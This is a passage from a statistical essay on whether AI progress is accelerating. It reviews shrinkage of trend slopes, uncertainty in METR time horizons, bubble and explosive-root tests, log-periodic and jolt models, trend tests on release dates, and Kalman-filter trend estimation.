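This pull towards the mean is called *shrinkage*, and it is strongest for the least certain slopes. Anthropic's fit with a break at Opus 4.6 gave a slope of 67 points a year. That slope depended heavily on two scores two months apart, which on their own give a standard error of about 17. If laboratories' slopes average 14 points a year with a standard deviation of 5, Anthropic's own data gets a weight of 8% and the estimate shrinks from 67 to 18. With a standard error of 2.5, the weight would be 80%, and a measured slope of 29 would shrink only to 26.

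Shrinkage makes it slower to detect that a laboratory really has pulled away from the others. With only three or four leading laboratories, the data provide little information about $\omega$, so the analyst largely chooses how strong the shrinkage is. A distribution with heavier tails helps, because it leaves a clearly outlying slope almost unchanged while still shrinking noisy ones.

The target of the shrinkage also matters. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, a penalty that pulled the steepness $\beta$ of every model's success curve towards zero. The penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which tilted the trend slightly upward. Shrinking the values towards their average instead gives, at full strength, the single shared $\beta$ that predicted best.

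*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) combines tasks, AI models and the trend over time in one Bayesian model. Each task has its own difficulty, which depends on human time plus a random term. If horizons grow exponentially, they double every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. But a straight line, two upward-curving shapes and an S-curve in ability all fitted the data about equally well. The straight line predicted that horizons would reach one month in September 2028 on average, while a quadratic predicted November 2027. Moss also tried a curve with a singularity, but the posterior for its date was practically the same as the prior, so a date from such a model comes almost entirely from the prior assumption.

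Horizon estimates at 80% success depend on what the model's random term includes. For Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave a horizon of about 110 minutes on a task of typical difficulty for its length, but only about 5 minutes on a randomly chosen task, because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry thought the likely explanation was that Moss included tasks whose human times were expert guesses, so errors in the guesses looked like differences in difficulty. The choice of definition matters less for the trend, since Moss found that it mostly shifts the level.

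Other models pool benchmarks. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from AI results on several benchmarks, links difficulty to human completion times where these have been measured, and infers the times for the remaining tasks. The time horizons it estimates double about every six months. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, has since moved Epoch's index to a Bayesian model also, partly so that users can compare two models directly. Such comparisons are useful for a frontier series because which models count as records depends on near-ties.

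Pooling assumes that the benchmarks are similar enough for data from one to improve estimates for the others. Epoch AI cautions that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have focused their training. A hierarchical model fitted to those three would give a precise estimate of a common acceleration but would provide no basis for extending it to other kinds of work.

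### Uncertainty in the human times

Moss treated the human time for each task as exact, as METR does, and warned that this made the intervals too narrow. Errors in these times could also distort the trend, because the longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, and only the newest models' horizons depend on those tasks.

METR tested this by adding more random error to the human times, 200 times at each noise level, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. With one $\beta$ for all models, Opus 4.6's horizon started at about 8 hours 20 minutes and fell only to 7 hours 51 minutes, so shrinkage had already removed most of the distortion.

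A 36% error in the newest horizon equals nearly three months of progress at a 131-day doubling time. If only the last of fifteen evenly spaced models is wrong by that much, the slope of a three-year trend changes by less than 3%. The same error can have a much larger effect on a test for a break in the latest few months.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, accounted for uncertainty in human completion times, some of which are averages of few attempts or, for tasks no human completed, guesses. This widened the intervals for the time horizons by 14%. If this uncertainty is independent of the errors METR already counts, including those from the choice of tasks, it adds about 30% to the variance, so the errors METR already counts remain the larger source of uncertainty.

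Failed attempts had a bigger effect. Someone who gives up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished, so averaging only the successes makes tasks look too short. Including failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowers them. Even if the oldest and newest models were at opposite ends of that range, the difference would be a fifth of a doubling. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every test, so the kinds of error tested are unlikely to explain a 1.4-fold acceleration by themselves. ErnestScribbler could not check whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. If they did, METR's recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for easy ones, and the true horizons would have grown faster than the published trend.

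## Tests for explosive growth borrowed from the study of financial bubbles

A break in trend separates two periods of steady progress. Progress could also speed up continuously, with each gain making the next one larger. Economists look for this pattern in asset prices, where a rise can attract buyers who push the price up further. They test whether a series grows faster the higher it gets.

### A coefficient above one

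The tests start from a regression of each value on the previous one:

$$y_t = \alpha + \rho\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

If $\rho$ is 0.9, a 10-point shock shrinks to 3.5 points after ten periods. If $\rho$ is exactly 1, the shock stays at 10 points permanently, and the series is a random walk with drift $\alpha$. Economists call this case a unit root. If $\rho$ is 1.05, the shock grows to 16 points after ten periods, and the series has an *explosive root*.

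In practice, analysts subtract $y_{t-1}$ from both sides and add a few recent changes to absorb short-run momentum:

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \beta\,y_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\psi_i\,\Delta y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \beta = \rho-1$$

This is the augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) regression, and the test statistic is the estimate of $\beta$ divided by its standard error. A right-tailed test is used to detect a $\beta$ above zero, rather than below zero as in the usual unit-root test.

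### Searching for the start of a bubble

A regression on the whole series can miss a bubble that fills only part of it. If the price later collapses, the series may even seem to return to a stable average. Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, therefore ran the test repeatedly:

1. Fit the regression to an initial stretch of data and record the test statistic.
2. Add one observation, refit, and repeat until the window covers the whole series.
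3. Compare the largest statistic with a critical value simulated from random walks, which allows for the repeated testing.
4. If the test finds a bubble, date its start to the first observation at which the statistic crosses the critical value for that date, and its end to the first later observation at which the statistic falls back below.

Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011) dated the start of the Nasdaq bubble to mid-1995, more than a year before Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, made his remark about "irrational exuberance" in December 1996.

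All these windows begin at the first observation, so an early boom and crash can hide a later boom. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2015) also varies the starting point. For each end date, the test computes a statistic for every window above a minimum length and keeps the largest. The sequence of these largest values is then used to date bubbles. On US share prices relative to dividends from 1871 to 2010, the new test found the well-known booms, while the older one found far fewer. In *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, a 2013 draft of the paper, the older test missed the 2007–08 crisis.

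The new test also flagged the banking panic of 1907 and the stock market crash of 1974. When $\beta$ is positive, a series that falls below $-\alpha/\beta$ keeps falling faster, so the test can flag a collapse as explosive. A frontier series cannot fall, so this kind of false detection cannot occur.

Shi, Phillips and Yu (2011), in *Specification Sensitivities in Right-Tailed Unit Root Testing for Financial Bubbles*, measured the power of the older test on simulated prices. In series of 200 observations, it detected 61% of bubbles that lasted a tenth of the sample and 88% of those that lasted a fifth. For bubbles lasting 15% of the sample, power fell from 89% when they began a fifth of the way through to 79% when they began three fifths of the way through. An acceleration at the end of an AI series would likewise be harder to detect than an earlier one.

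### Logarithms and drift

None of the studies of AI progress described so far used these recursive tests, and it is unclear whether anyone has published work applying them to AI. The method would need several changes, starting with the scale.

Ordinary exponential growth is explosive in raw units. If time horizons double every 131 days, each month's horizon in minutes is 1.17 times the last, so $\rho$ is 1.17. For comparison, Shi and colleagues used a coefficient of about 1.04 for bubbles in simulated series of 200 observations. On a logarithmic scale, the same growth adds 0.16 a month and $\rho$ is 1. So only a test on logarithms can provide evidence of superexponential growth. The ECI can be tested without taking logarithms, because equal gains in points already correspond roughly to equal percentage gains in the time horizon.

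Taking logarithms leaves a steady upward drift, which would look like explosive growth in a regression without the intercept $\alpha$. The result would also depend on the units. At a horizon of one hour, a monthly gain of 0.16 in the log horizon implies a coefficient of 1.04 if horizons are measured in minutes and 1.02 if they are measured in seconds.

The invented index used to introduce level shifts and trend breaks shows how large this error can be. Its nine quarterly records are 100, 102, 104, 111, 113, 115, 119, 123 and 127. Without an intercept, the estimate of $\beta$ is 0.03 and the test statistic is 5.5, which looks like overwhelming evidence of explosive growth. With an intercept, the estimate is still 0.03, but the statistic falls to 0.35. The slope does double at month 15, but the earlier one-off jump keeps the test from detecting the change.

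The critical value must also allow for drift. In a random walk without drift, estimates of $\beta$ tend to be too low, so even a modest positive statistic is unusual. Strong drift removes most of this bias, and large statistics become more common. Shi and colleagues found that, with a minimum window of a fifth of the sample, a constant drift raises the 5% critical value for the older test from 1.39 to 2.79 in long series.

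On monthly Nasdaq prices from 1973 to 2009, their test found a bubble at the 10% level when they assumed negligible drift, but not when they assumed constant drift. The regression and its statistic were the same in both cases.

For stock prices, Shi and colleagues preferred the version with negligible drift, partly because it detected more bubbles. That choice would be hard to defend for AI progress, where drift is large relative to the random shocks. At 14 points a year and a record every two months, the ECI frontier rises by about 56 points over 25 records. Random-walk shocks of 1.5 points per record would move it by only about 7 points in either direction.

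### Two dozen uneven observations

The minimum window is usually a fraction $0.01 + 1.8/\sqrt{T}$ of a series with $T$ observations. For 25 observations, this fraction is 37%, or 9 observations. At one record every two months, the first test can run only 16 months after the series begins. Nine records give eight gains, and the regression must use them to estimate an intercept, $\beta$ and the size of the noise. Including one lagged change would leave seven gains and add a coefficient. With this minimum window, the older test compares 17 windows and the newer one 153.

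A simple approximation shows how large an acceleration the test needs. If the gain per record rises steadily by a total of $\Delta$ over $n$ gains, and random-walk shocks have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected statistic is about

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{12}}$$

Shi and colleagues give a 5% critical value of 3.25 for 100 observations with constant drift and a minimum window of 40%. The value for 25 observations is probably higher. With 24 gains and 1.5-point shocks, the test statistic would reach even 3.25 only if the gain per record rose by about 3.4 points, which on the ECI means from 2.3 points to nearly 6.

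The test is also slow to detect a sudden change. Suppose the pace doubles from 2.33 to 4.67 points per record halfway through the 25 records. Four records after the doubling, the expected statistic is about 2.0. It is about 2.4 after six records and 3.0 after twelve, and after two years it is still below 3.25. With the same noise, a CUSUM given the old trend and the size of the change needs about four records to detect it. The bubble tests date a change to the moment the statistic crosses its critical value, so their start date would be no earlier than the alarm.

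The regression also assumes equal spacing, but release dates are irregular. Steady progress of 14 points a year would produce a gain of 0.6 points over the shortest gap between the ECI's reasoning records and 4.0 points over the longest. If releases become more frequent, the gains per record shrink, and the test could miss a real acceleration. Interpolating between records gives evenly spaced values but adds no information. It also creates runs of identical gains, which make the noise look smaller than it is.

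A better approach is to divide each gain by the time it took, regress this rate on the previous score with more weight on longer gaps, and simulate critical values using the actual release dates. The simulation should include the wider error bars of recent models, because a few large errors at the end of a short series can resemble explosive growth.

### The log-periodic power law

Physicists who study financial crashes try to estimate the date at which a bubble becomes unstable. *Crashes as Critical Points* (Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, 2000) models a market in which some traders imitate their neighbours. As imitation strengthens, more traders may sell at the same moment, so the *hazard rate* $h(t)$ rises. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a crash happens now if it has not happened yet.

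Rational investors stay in the market only if faster growth compensates them for the risk. If a crash would wipe out a fraction $\kappa$ of the price, the logarithm of the price must rise at a rate of $\kappa h(t)$. For example, a 5% monthly chance of losing 20% requires growth of 1% a month. If the hazard rises towards a critical date $t_c$ and oscillates on the way, the price follows the formula given in *Note on log-periodic description of 2008 financial crash* (2010), here with different letters:

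$$\ln p(t) = a + b\,(t_c-t)^m\Big[1+c\cos\big(\omega\ln(t_c-t)+\phi\big)\Big]$$

The power $m$ controls how the price accelerates, and the cosine adds oscillations that get faster as $t_c$ approaches. The time left until $t_c$ shrinks by a constant factor, $e^{2\pi/\omega}$, from one peak to the next. If that factor is 2, successive peaks might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before $t_c$. *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* explains that the oscillations depend on a particular kind of repeating structure in the network of traders.

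In principle, three peaks are enough to estimate the critical date. If they come at $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$,

$$t_c = \frac{t_1t_3-t_2^2}{t_1+t_3-2t_2}$$

Peaks at months −16, −8 and −4 give a critical date of month 0. If the middle peak is one month later, the critical date moves to month −2.5, and if it is one month earlier, to month 8.5. A two-month range for one peak becomes an 11-month range for the critical date. Fitting the whole curve uses more data but requires estimating seven constants.

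Johansen and colleagues reported the predicted patterns before the Wall Street crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987 and the Hong Kong crash of 1997. Critics objected that the pattern did not reliably lead to the predicted event. *Reply to Johansen's comment* points out that the crash often came before the critical date, and that Japanese government bonds declined smoothly in 1995 instead of crashing. Johansen had counted that decline as a crash because it was large for a bond, but the critics thought this was validating the theory after the fact.

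The model allows a crash at any time before $t_c$, and the bubble can also end without one. This answers part of the objection but makes the theory harder to refute. *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* (1999) defends the model by arguing that the spacing factor was similar across all the events studied, which would be surprising if the oscillations were due to chance. This argument depends on how the events were selected, so forecasts are a better test.

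*Predicting critical crashes* tested the model on the Dow Jones index. When the analysis issued a warning for every fit whose hazard rate stayed positive, 26% of the warnings were correct. Also requiring $\omega$ to lie between 7 and 13 raised this to 54%, but the share of pre-crash observations that produced a warning fell from 42% to 28%. Both sets of warnings were much more accurate than guessing, since only about 5% of all observations came shortly before a crash. However, successive fits share most of their data, so the 65 correct warnings represent far fewer independent successes. The comparison with guessing would also be too favourable if the range for $\omega$ had been chosen using the same crashes.

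### A critical date for world population

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, applied the same ideas to 2,000 years of population data, world output and share prices. They estimated a critical date of 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and the economy. They interpreted this date as a change of regime, since an infinite population is impossible.

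Their analysis shows that such data determine the date poorly. They described direct fits of a power law as "highly degenerate", because many solutions had nearly the same error. When they fixed the critical date at 2030, 2040 or 2050, all three curves captured the recent acceleration. Later dates fitted recent population better but early population worse. When they estimated the critical date from the population data with a plain power law, they got 2078, 26 years later than their preferred estimate.

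Johansen and Sornette argued that log-periodic oscillations account for much of the variation around the power law and so help to locate the date of the singularity, but they acknowledged that extra flexibility is bound to improve the fit. Population growth peaked about 80 years before the proposed singularity. They explained this peak as the smoothing expected near any real critical point, so even a slowdown counted as consistent with the theory.

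These problems would be worse with AI data. The log-periodic formula has five more constants than a straight line, so for the 23 ECI records it would have a better BIC only if it made the data more than 2,500 times as probable as the line did. Major releases followed by quiet months also create oscillations around a trend. The formula is motivated by imitation among traders, which has no obvious counterpart in AI development.

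### The search for jolts

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes a test designed for AI. He defines a "jolt" as a positive third derivative of capability $C(t)$, meaning that the acceleration is increasing, and calls such growth superexponential.

A positive third derivative doesn't distinguish superexponential growth from ordinary exponential growth, because the third derivative of $e^{kt}$ is $k^3e^{kt}$, which is always positive. Cubic growth, $C = t^3$, also has a positive third derivative, although its doubling time keeps getting longer. So does a logistic curve above 79% of its ceiling, because its deceleration shrinks as it levels off. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative doesn't guarantee shorter doubling times, but still uses it as the criterion for detection.

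Orban also defines a dimensionless version that is more useful:

$$J_N = \frac{C'''\,C}{C'\,C''}$$

This ratio is 1 for an exponential, $1+2B$ for the hyperbola with exponent $B$ discussed earlier, and one third for cubic growth. A test for values above 1 would therefore separate these three cases, but Orban's detector tests for a positive third derivative.

The detector smooths the data, estimates derivatives, and combines the height, shape and duration of any peak. Orban tested it on artificial series with exponential, logistic and jolting growth. The detector found 95% of jolts at low noise, 92% at medium noise and 85% at high noise, with false-positive rates of 5%, 8% and 15%. At high noise, it is only 5.7 times as likely to report a jolt when there is one as when there is none.

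Orban did not test the detector on any real AI series. Even the case study of AI agents uses simulated performance. Orban writes in the abstract that empirical validation must wait for suitable data, so the later statement that the paper's "empirical explorations" support the hypothesis is too strong.

Real data would be much harder to analyse, because each differentiation amplifies noise. With four equally spaced scores, the simplest estimate of the third derivative uses

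$$y_4-3y_3+3y_2-y_1$$

If the scores have independent errors, the variance of this combination is 20 times that of a single score. With 1.5-point noise, its standard deviation is 6.7 points, almost as much as the ECI frontier gains over four records. Smoothing across more records reduces the noise but makes any recent change in pace harder to detect.

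## Whether AI models are being released faster

Release dates contain much less measurement error than capability scores, so they seem better suited to detecting acceleration. In September 2026, a chart that drew almost a million views on the social network X showed OpenAI and Anthropic releasing a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted a major release every day by early 2027, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). A common explanation is that AI now helps build its successors. The management professor Ethan Mollick argued in June 2026 that even very limited self-improvement should make companies release models faster, and that this was already happening at Anthropic and OpenAI.

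### Constant and rising rates

The *Poisson process* is the simplest model of events in time. With a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of an event in the next short interval is the same whatever happened before. The number of events in $T$ days then averages $\lambda T$, and the gaps between events average $1/\lambda$ days but vary a lot. If gaps average 53 days, one in seven lasts longer than 104 days and a quarter are shorter than 16. If the rate $\lambda(t)$ changes over time, the expected number of events in a period is the area under the rate curve over that period.

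The *Laplace trend test* uses the fact that, at a constant rate, $n$ events fall in a window like $n$ points scattered at random. Their average date $\bar t$ should be near the middle of the window, so the test measures how far it is from there:

$$U = \frac{\bar t - T/2}{T/\sqrt{12n}}$$

If the rate is constant, $U$ is approximately standard normal. A value above 1.645 is evidence of a rising rate at the one-sided 5% level.

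The *power-law* or *Crow–AMSAA model*, which engineers use to track equipment failures, also estimates how fast the rate changes:

$$\lambda(t) = a\beta t^{\beta-1}, \qquad \hat\beta = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(T/t_i)}$$

Here $N$ counts all events after the start, including one on the last day of the window. The rate is constant if $\beta$ is 1 and rises if $\beta$ is larger.

### Thirteen records in 635 days

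Epoch AI's 13 record-setting reasoning models run from o1-mini on 12 September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The gaps between successive releases were 96, 104, 16, 55, 58, 61, 42, 23, 56, 28, 49 and 47 days. The first six gaps average 65 days and the last six average 41, which looks like a clear speed-up.

The 11 records between the two endpoints fall on day 366 on average, compared with a midpoint of day 317.5. This gives $U = 0.88$ and a one-sided p-value of 0.19. The power-law model gives $\hat\beta = 1.6$, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 2.5 and a one-sided p-value of 0.12. Neither test rules out a constant rate.

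More records at the recent pace would not change this. If one arrived every 41 days after Claude Fable 5, $U$ would never exceed 0.93, because the slow early period would still contain only a few events while the fast period became the norm. At one record every 25 days, six more would be enough, and at one every 20 days, four. If the rate rises by a factor $R$ halfway through the window, the expected statistic is about

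$$\frac{\sqrt{3n}}{2}\cdot\frac{R-1}{R+1}$$

The expected test statistic reaches 1.645 with 33 events if the release rate doubles and with 68 if it rises 1.6-fold. With that many events, the test would detect the change only about half the time.

Newer models have set records since June. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, covered Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released Astra two days later. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Fable 5.2 was out by 10 November, when it led a 3D scene leaderboard (EconoTimes, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo*, 2026).

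| Records counted | Events in the test | $U$ | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to Claude Fable 5 | 11 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| The same, including the wait until 1 September | 12 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Up to GPT-6 Astra, with Fable 5.1 | 13 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Up to GPT-6 Astra, without Fable 5.1 | 12 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Adding Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November | 15 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| The same, with two more records since Astra | 17 | 1.81 | 0.04 |

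Fable 5.1 may have set its record by a narrow margin. Its score is 1.5 points above Fable 5's score from 1 September, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by about a point between the two sets of estimates, and Fable 5's may have risen too. The last two rows are hypothetical and assume that both November models set records on 10 November. The final row also adds two evenly spaced records after Astra. Adding or removing two records can therefore change whether the result is significant.

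### Bursts and regular gaps

Both tests assume that one release does not affect the timing of the next, but companies watch each other. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly attributed the recent pace to everyone returning from summer holidays. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the quiet weeks before to a caution flag in motor racing and pointed to a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. A long gap can therefore reflect the calendar or politics, and the burst that follows may contain models that were ready earlier.

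A *Hawkes process* allows each event to trigger others:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i<t}\eta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

The background rate is $\mu$. Each release raises the rate, and this effect fades at speed $\omega$. On average a release directly triggers $\eta$ more, so the long-run rate is $\mu/(1-\eta)$ if $\eta$ is below 1. Over a long window, this clustering multiplies the standard deviation of $U$ by about $1/(1-\eta)$. If every two releases trigger one more on average, the standard deviation doubles and a nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 21% of the time. Stronger rivalry would also raise $\eta$, and therefore the release rate, even if research were no faster.

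The 13 records up to June show the opposite pattern. Their gaps have a standard deviation of 26 days, half of what a Poisson process with the same average gap would produce, which makes the Laplace test too cautious. In a test that shuffles the 12 gaps, only 4 or 5% of orderings place the records as late, on average, as the actual order does. Adding Fable 5.1 and Astra raises this to about 6%, and adding Astra alone raises it to about 18%. The evidence that gaps are getting shorter is therefore stronger than the Laplace p-value suggests, but still fragile. Ten of the 13 records came from OpenAI, so the regular spacing may largely reflect its product schedule.

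### What counts as a release

Counts of all major releases show a much clearer rise. The viral chart's averages imply five releases by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, and 新智元 counts 14 in the first 265 days of 2026. If the rate had not changed, a difference this large would occur about 0.5% of the time. However, the chart attracted attention partly because the difference was so large, so the 0.5% figure may overstate the evidence for a change.

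Other counts give very different rates. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts flagship text and reasoning models from seven companies. 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026) reports the newspaper Nikkei's count of US and Chinese models.

| Count | Earlier average gap | 2026 average gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, viral chart | 73 days (2023) | 18 days |
| Seven companies, Segreto | 38 days (2023), 14 days (2025) | about 8 days (first half) |
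| US and Chinese models, Nikkei | about 130 days | 44 days (since April) |
| All models with an ECI score | 5.5 days (first half of 2025) | 4.4 days (first half) |

Counting more companies shortens the average gap between releases even if no company speeds up, because the companies' release rates add together. The 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic that 新智元 listed came 19 days apart on average. Including at least 28 more from ten Chinese companies reduces the gap to about six days.

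Counting each company separately avoids this problem but leaves few releases per company. *Plotting AI model release cadence*, a blog post that set out to test Mollick's claim, counts 13 releases by Anthropic, 11 by OpenAI, 8 by Google, 7 by Meta and 5 by DeepSeek between early 2023 and mid-2026. It concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI are accelerating and the other three are not. The evidence against acceleration at those three is weak, because if a company with eight releases had doubled its rate halfway through, the Laplace test would detect it only about one time in five.

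The trend also depends on which product lines are counted. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second. Its Opus models came out on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September, 57 and 60 days apart, so the shorter average must come from Anthropic's other models. The Opus line did speed up somewhat over a longer period, since its four gaps from May 2025 to April 2026 averaged 82 days.

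Minor variants can make up a large share of a release count. Runeval's *Model Radar* lists 12 model releases by four developers between 13 September and 13 October 2026, and five of them are versions of a single image model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Developers also often release several sizes of one model on the same day. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and Meta released four sizes of LLaMA on one day in February 2023, so counting every size can inflate the totals for early years as well as recent ones. Counting each launch as one event is safer, because models launched together are not independent.

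Limited releases also complicate the count. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users over the following days (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). A delay of a few days barely affects the test, but some models stay restricted for much longer. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Claude Mythos Preview at the top of Anthropic's AECI with 159.2, but Epoch's table of releases omits it. Counting it as an extra record in April 2026 would raise $U$ from 0.88 to 1.24. If it also kept GPT-5.5 Pro from setting a record two weeks later, $U$ would be 0.85.

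Which public models count as records depends on the index. Artificial Analysis scores Claude Opus 5 above Claude Fable 5, while Epoch AI scores it below. Epoch also re-estimates all its scores together as new results arrive, so a model can later lose its record. Requiring each record to beat the last by at least one point would remove three of the 13 records but leave $U$ at 0.89.

### More releases, smaller steps

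A company that splits a 6-point improvement into three 2-point releases triples its release rate without making faster progress. The pace of a frontier is the average step divided by the average gap:

$$\text{points per year} = \frac{\text{points per record}}{\text{years per record}}$$

GPT-5, released close to the midpoint of the reasoning series, splits the records into two periods of similar length.

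| Period | Average gap | Average step | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to GPT-5 | 66 days | 2.7 points | 14.8 points a year |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 44 days | 1.8 points | 14.9 points a year |

Records came 1.5 times as often, but each step was a third smaller, so the pace barely changed. This result depends on where the series is split. Splitting it at GPT-5 Pro, two months later, gives a pace of 12.8 points a year before and 18.2 after, because that model scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5. These cases cannot be told apart from release dates alone, which is why Epoch also ran its curve comparison on interpolated scores.

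Companies also have commercial reasons to release more often. IT之家's article quotes Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at Notre Dame, who says developers are competing for customers' budgets and want to show that they innovate at least as fast as their rivals. A higher release rate is therefore weak evidence of faster research unless each release still improves on the previous one by as much as before.

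### Placebo dates

Claims about release dates are often based on comparing progress before and after a famous launch. Analysts can check such a claim by running the same comparison at dates when nothing special happened, much as medical trials use placebos to guard against false improvements. If the launch date does not stand out from the others, the comparison provides no evidence that the launch mattered.

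In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) applied this check to AI milestones. They modelled US patent publications in eight areas of AI as a Hawkes process in which activity in one area can trigger activity in another, and combined this with a monthly index of Google searches for 20 AI terms. For each month of 2022, they took a window of about two years and compared a single fit to the whole window with separate fits before and after that month. Each month's score combined the improvements in predicting patents and searches.

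Four of the months contained milestones: the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's AI Bill of Rights, and ChatGPT. The other eight were placebos. February, a placebo month, had the highest score, at 0.36. The milestone months ranked 2nd, 5th, 9th and 11th out of 12, with ChatGPT's month the lowest of the four. Their average rank was 6.75, while the expected average for four months picked at random is 6.5. The average score was −2.09 for milestones and −2.26 for placebos. Rafe and Das write that no milestone reached the top three, but their table ranks DALL-E 2 second.

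The study is weak evidence that the milestones had no effect. Patents and searches measure activity and attention rather than capability. US patent applications are also usually published about 18 months after filing, so a launch in November 2022 could hardly affect them within a year. Neighbouring windows share almost all their data, so a placebo month next to a milestone picks up much of the same change. With only 12 months to rank, even first place would have had a one-in-twelve (8%) chance of occurring at random.

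The same check on Epoch's records gives no reason to single out Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, as the point after which they came faster. The average gap between records fell from 62 days before that point to 41 after it, a 1.5-fold increase in rate. But the series can be split at any of 11 records, and the later gaps are shorter on average in every case. The split at Gemini 3 Pro produces the fifth-largest increase.

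## Estimating a hidden rate of progress from many incomplete series

Scores, time horizons and release dates are indirect evidence of the underlying pace of progress. A *state-space model* treats that pace as a hidden quantity that changes over time and estimates it from the available measurements, even if they are irregular, incomplete and unequally precise. Economists use such models to estimate how fast an economy is growing before the official figures come out.

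### The local linear trend

The basic version has a hidden level $\mu$ and a hidden slope $\beta$:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \beta_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

$$\beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + \zeta_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the score of the $t$-th record, and the three errors are independent and normal. Measurement error $\varepsilon$ affects only one score. A shock $\eta$ permanently shifts the level. The last error, $\zeta$, changes the slope, and its standard deviation $\sigma_\zeta$ determines how fast the slope can drift. Without $\eta$ and $\zeta$, the model is a straight line with independent errors. With $\eta$ but not $\zeta$, it is a random walk with drift, observed with measurement error. An analyst who fits the full model doesn't have to choose between these kinds of noise in advance, but a short series may not contain enough information to tell them apart.

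The *Kalman filter*, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, updates the estimates one score at a time. For example, the estimated level might be 149.7 and the estimated gain 2.3 points per record, which is about 14 points a year if there is a record every two months.

1. Predict the next score by adding the gain to the level, which gives 152.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. If that is 155, the surprise $v$ is 3 points.
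3. Add a share of the surprise to each estimate:

$$\hat\mu_t = \hat\mu_{t-1}+\hat\beta_{t-1}+k_1v, \qquad \hat\beta_t = \hat\beta_{t-1}+k_2v$$

The shares, called gains, depend on how uncertain the prediction was compared with the new score:

$$k_1 = \frac{P_{\mu\mu}}{P_{\mu\mu}+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{P_{\mu\beta}}{P_{\mu\mu}+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

$P_{\mu\mu}$ is the variance of the predicted level, and $P_{\mu\beta}$ is its covariance with the slope. The covariance is positive because underestimating the slope also makes the predicted level too low. With gains of 0.49 for the level and 0.16 for the slope, the level estimate rises to 153.5 and the slope estimate rises from 14 to about 17 points a year. The filter also updates the variances, which grow between scores and shrink with each new score.

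The model can handle uneven release dates with a small change, multiplying the slope by the time between releases and allowing more drift over longer gaps. Imprecise scores automatically get less weight. In the middle of a series like the one above, a score as uncertain as the three earliest in Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 break would move the estimated level by less than 3% of the difference between the score and its predicted value.

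### How much drift to allow

The filter's estimates depend largely on the choice of $\sigma_\zeta$. The next table assumes 1.5-point measurement noise, no shocks to the level and a long series with a record every two months. Drift is the standard deviation of the change in pace over one year. The pace suddenly doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, and the middle columns give the average estimate afterwards.

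| Assumed drift | Effect of one score 3 points too high | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months | Standard error reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.7 | 15.5 | 18.0 | 20.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 | +2.9 | 19.3 | 24.7 | 27.6 | 3.6 |
| 15 | +6.7 | 24.1 | 28.3 | 28.4 | 8.4 |

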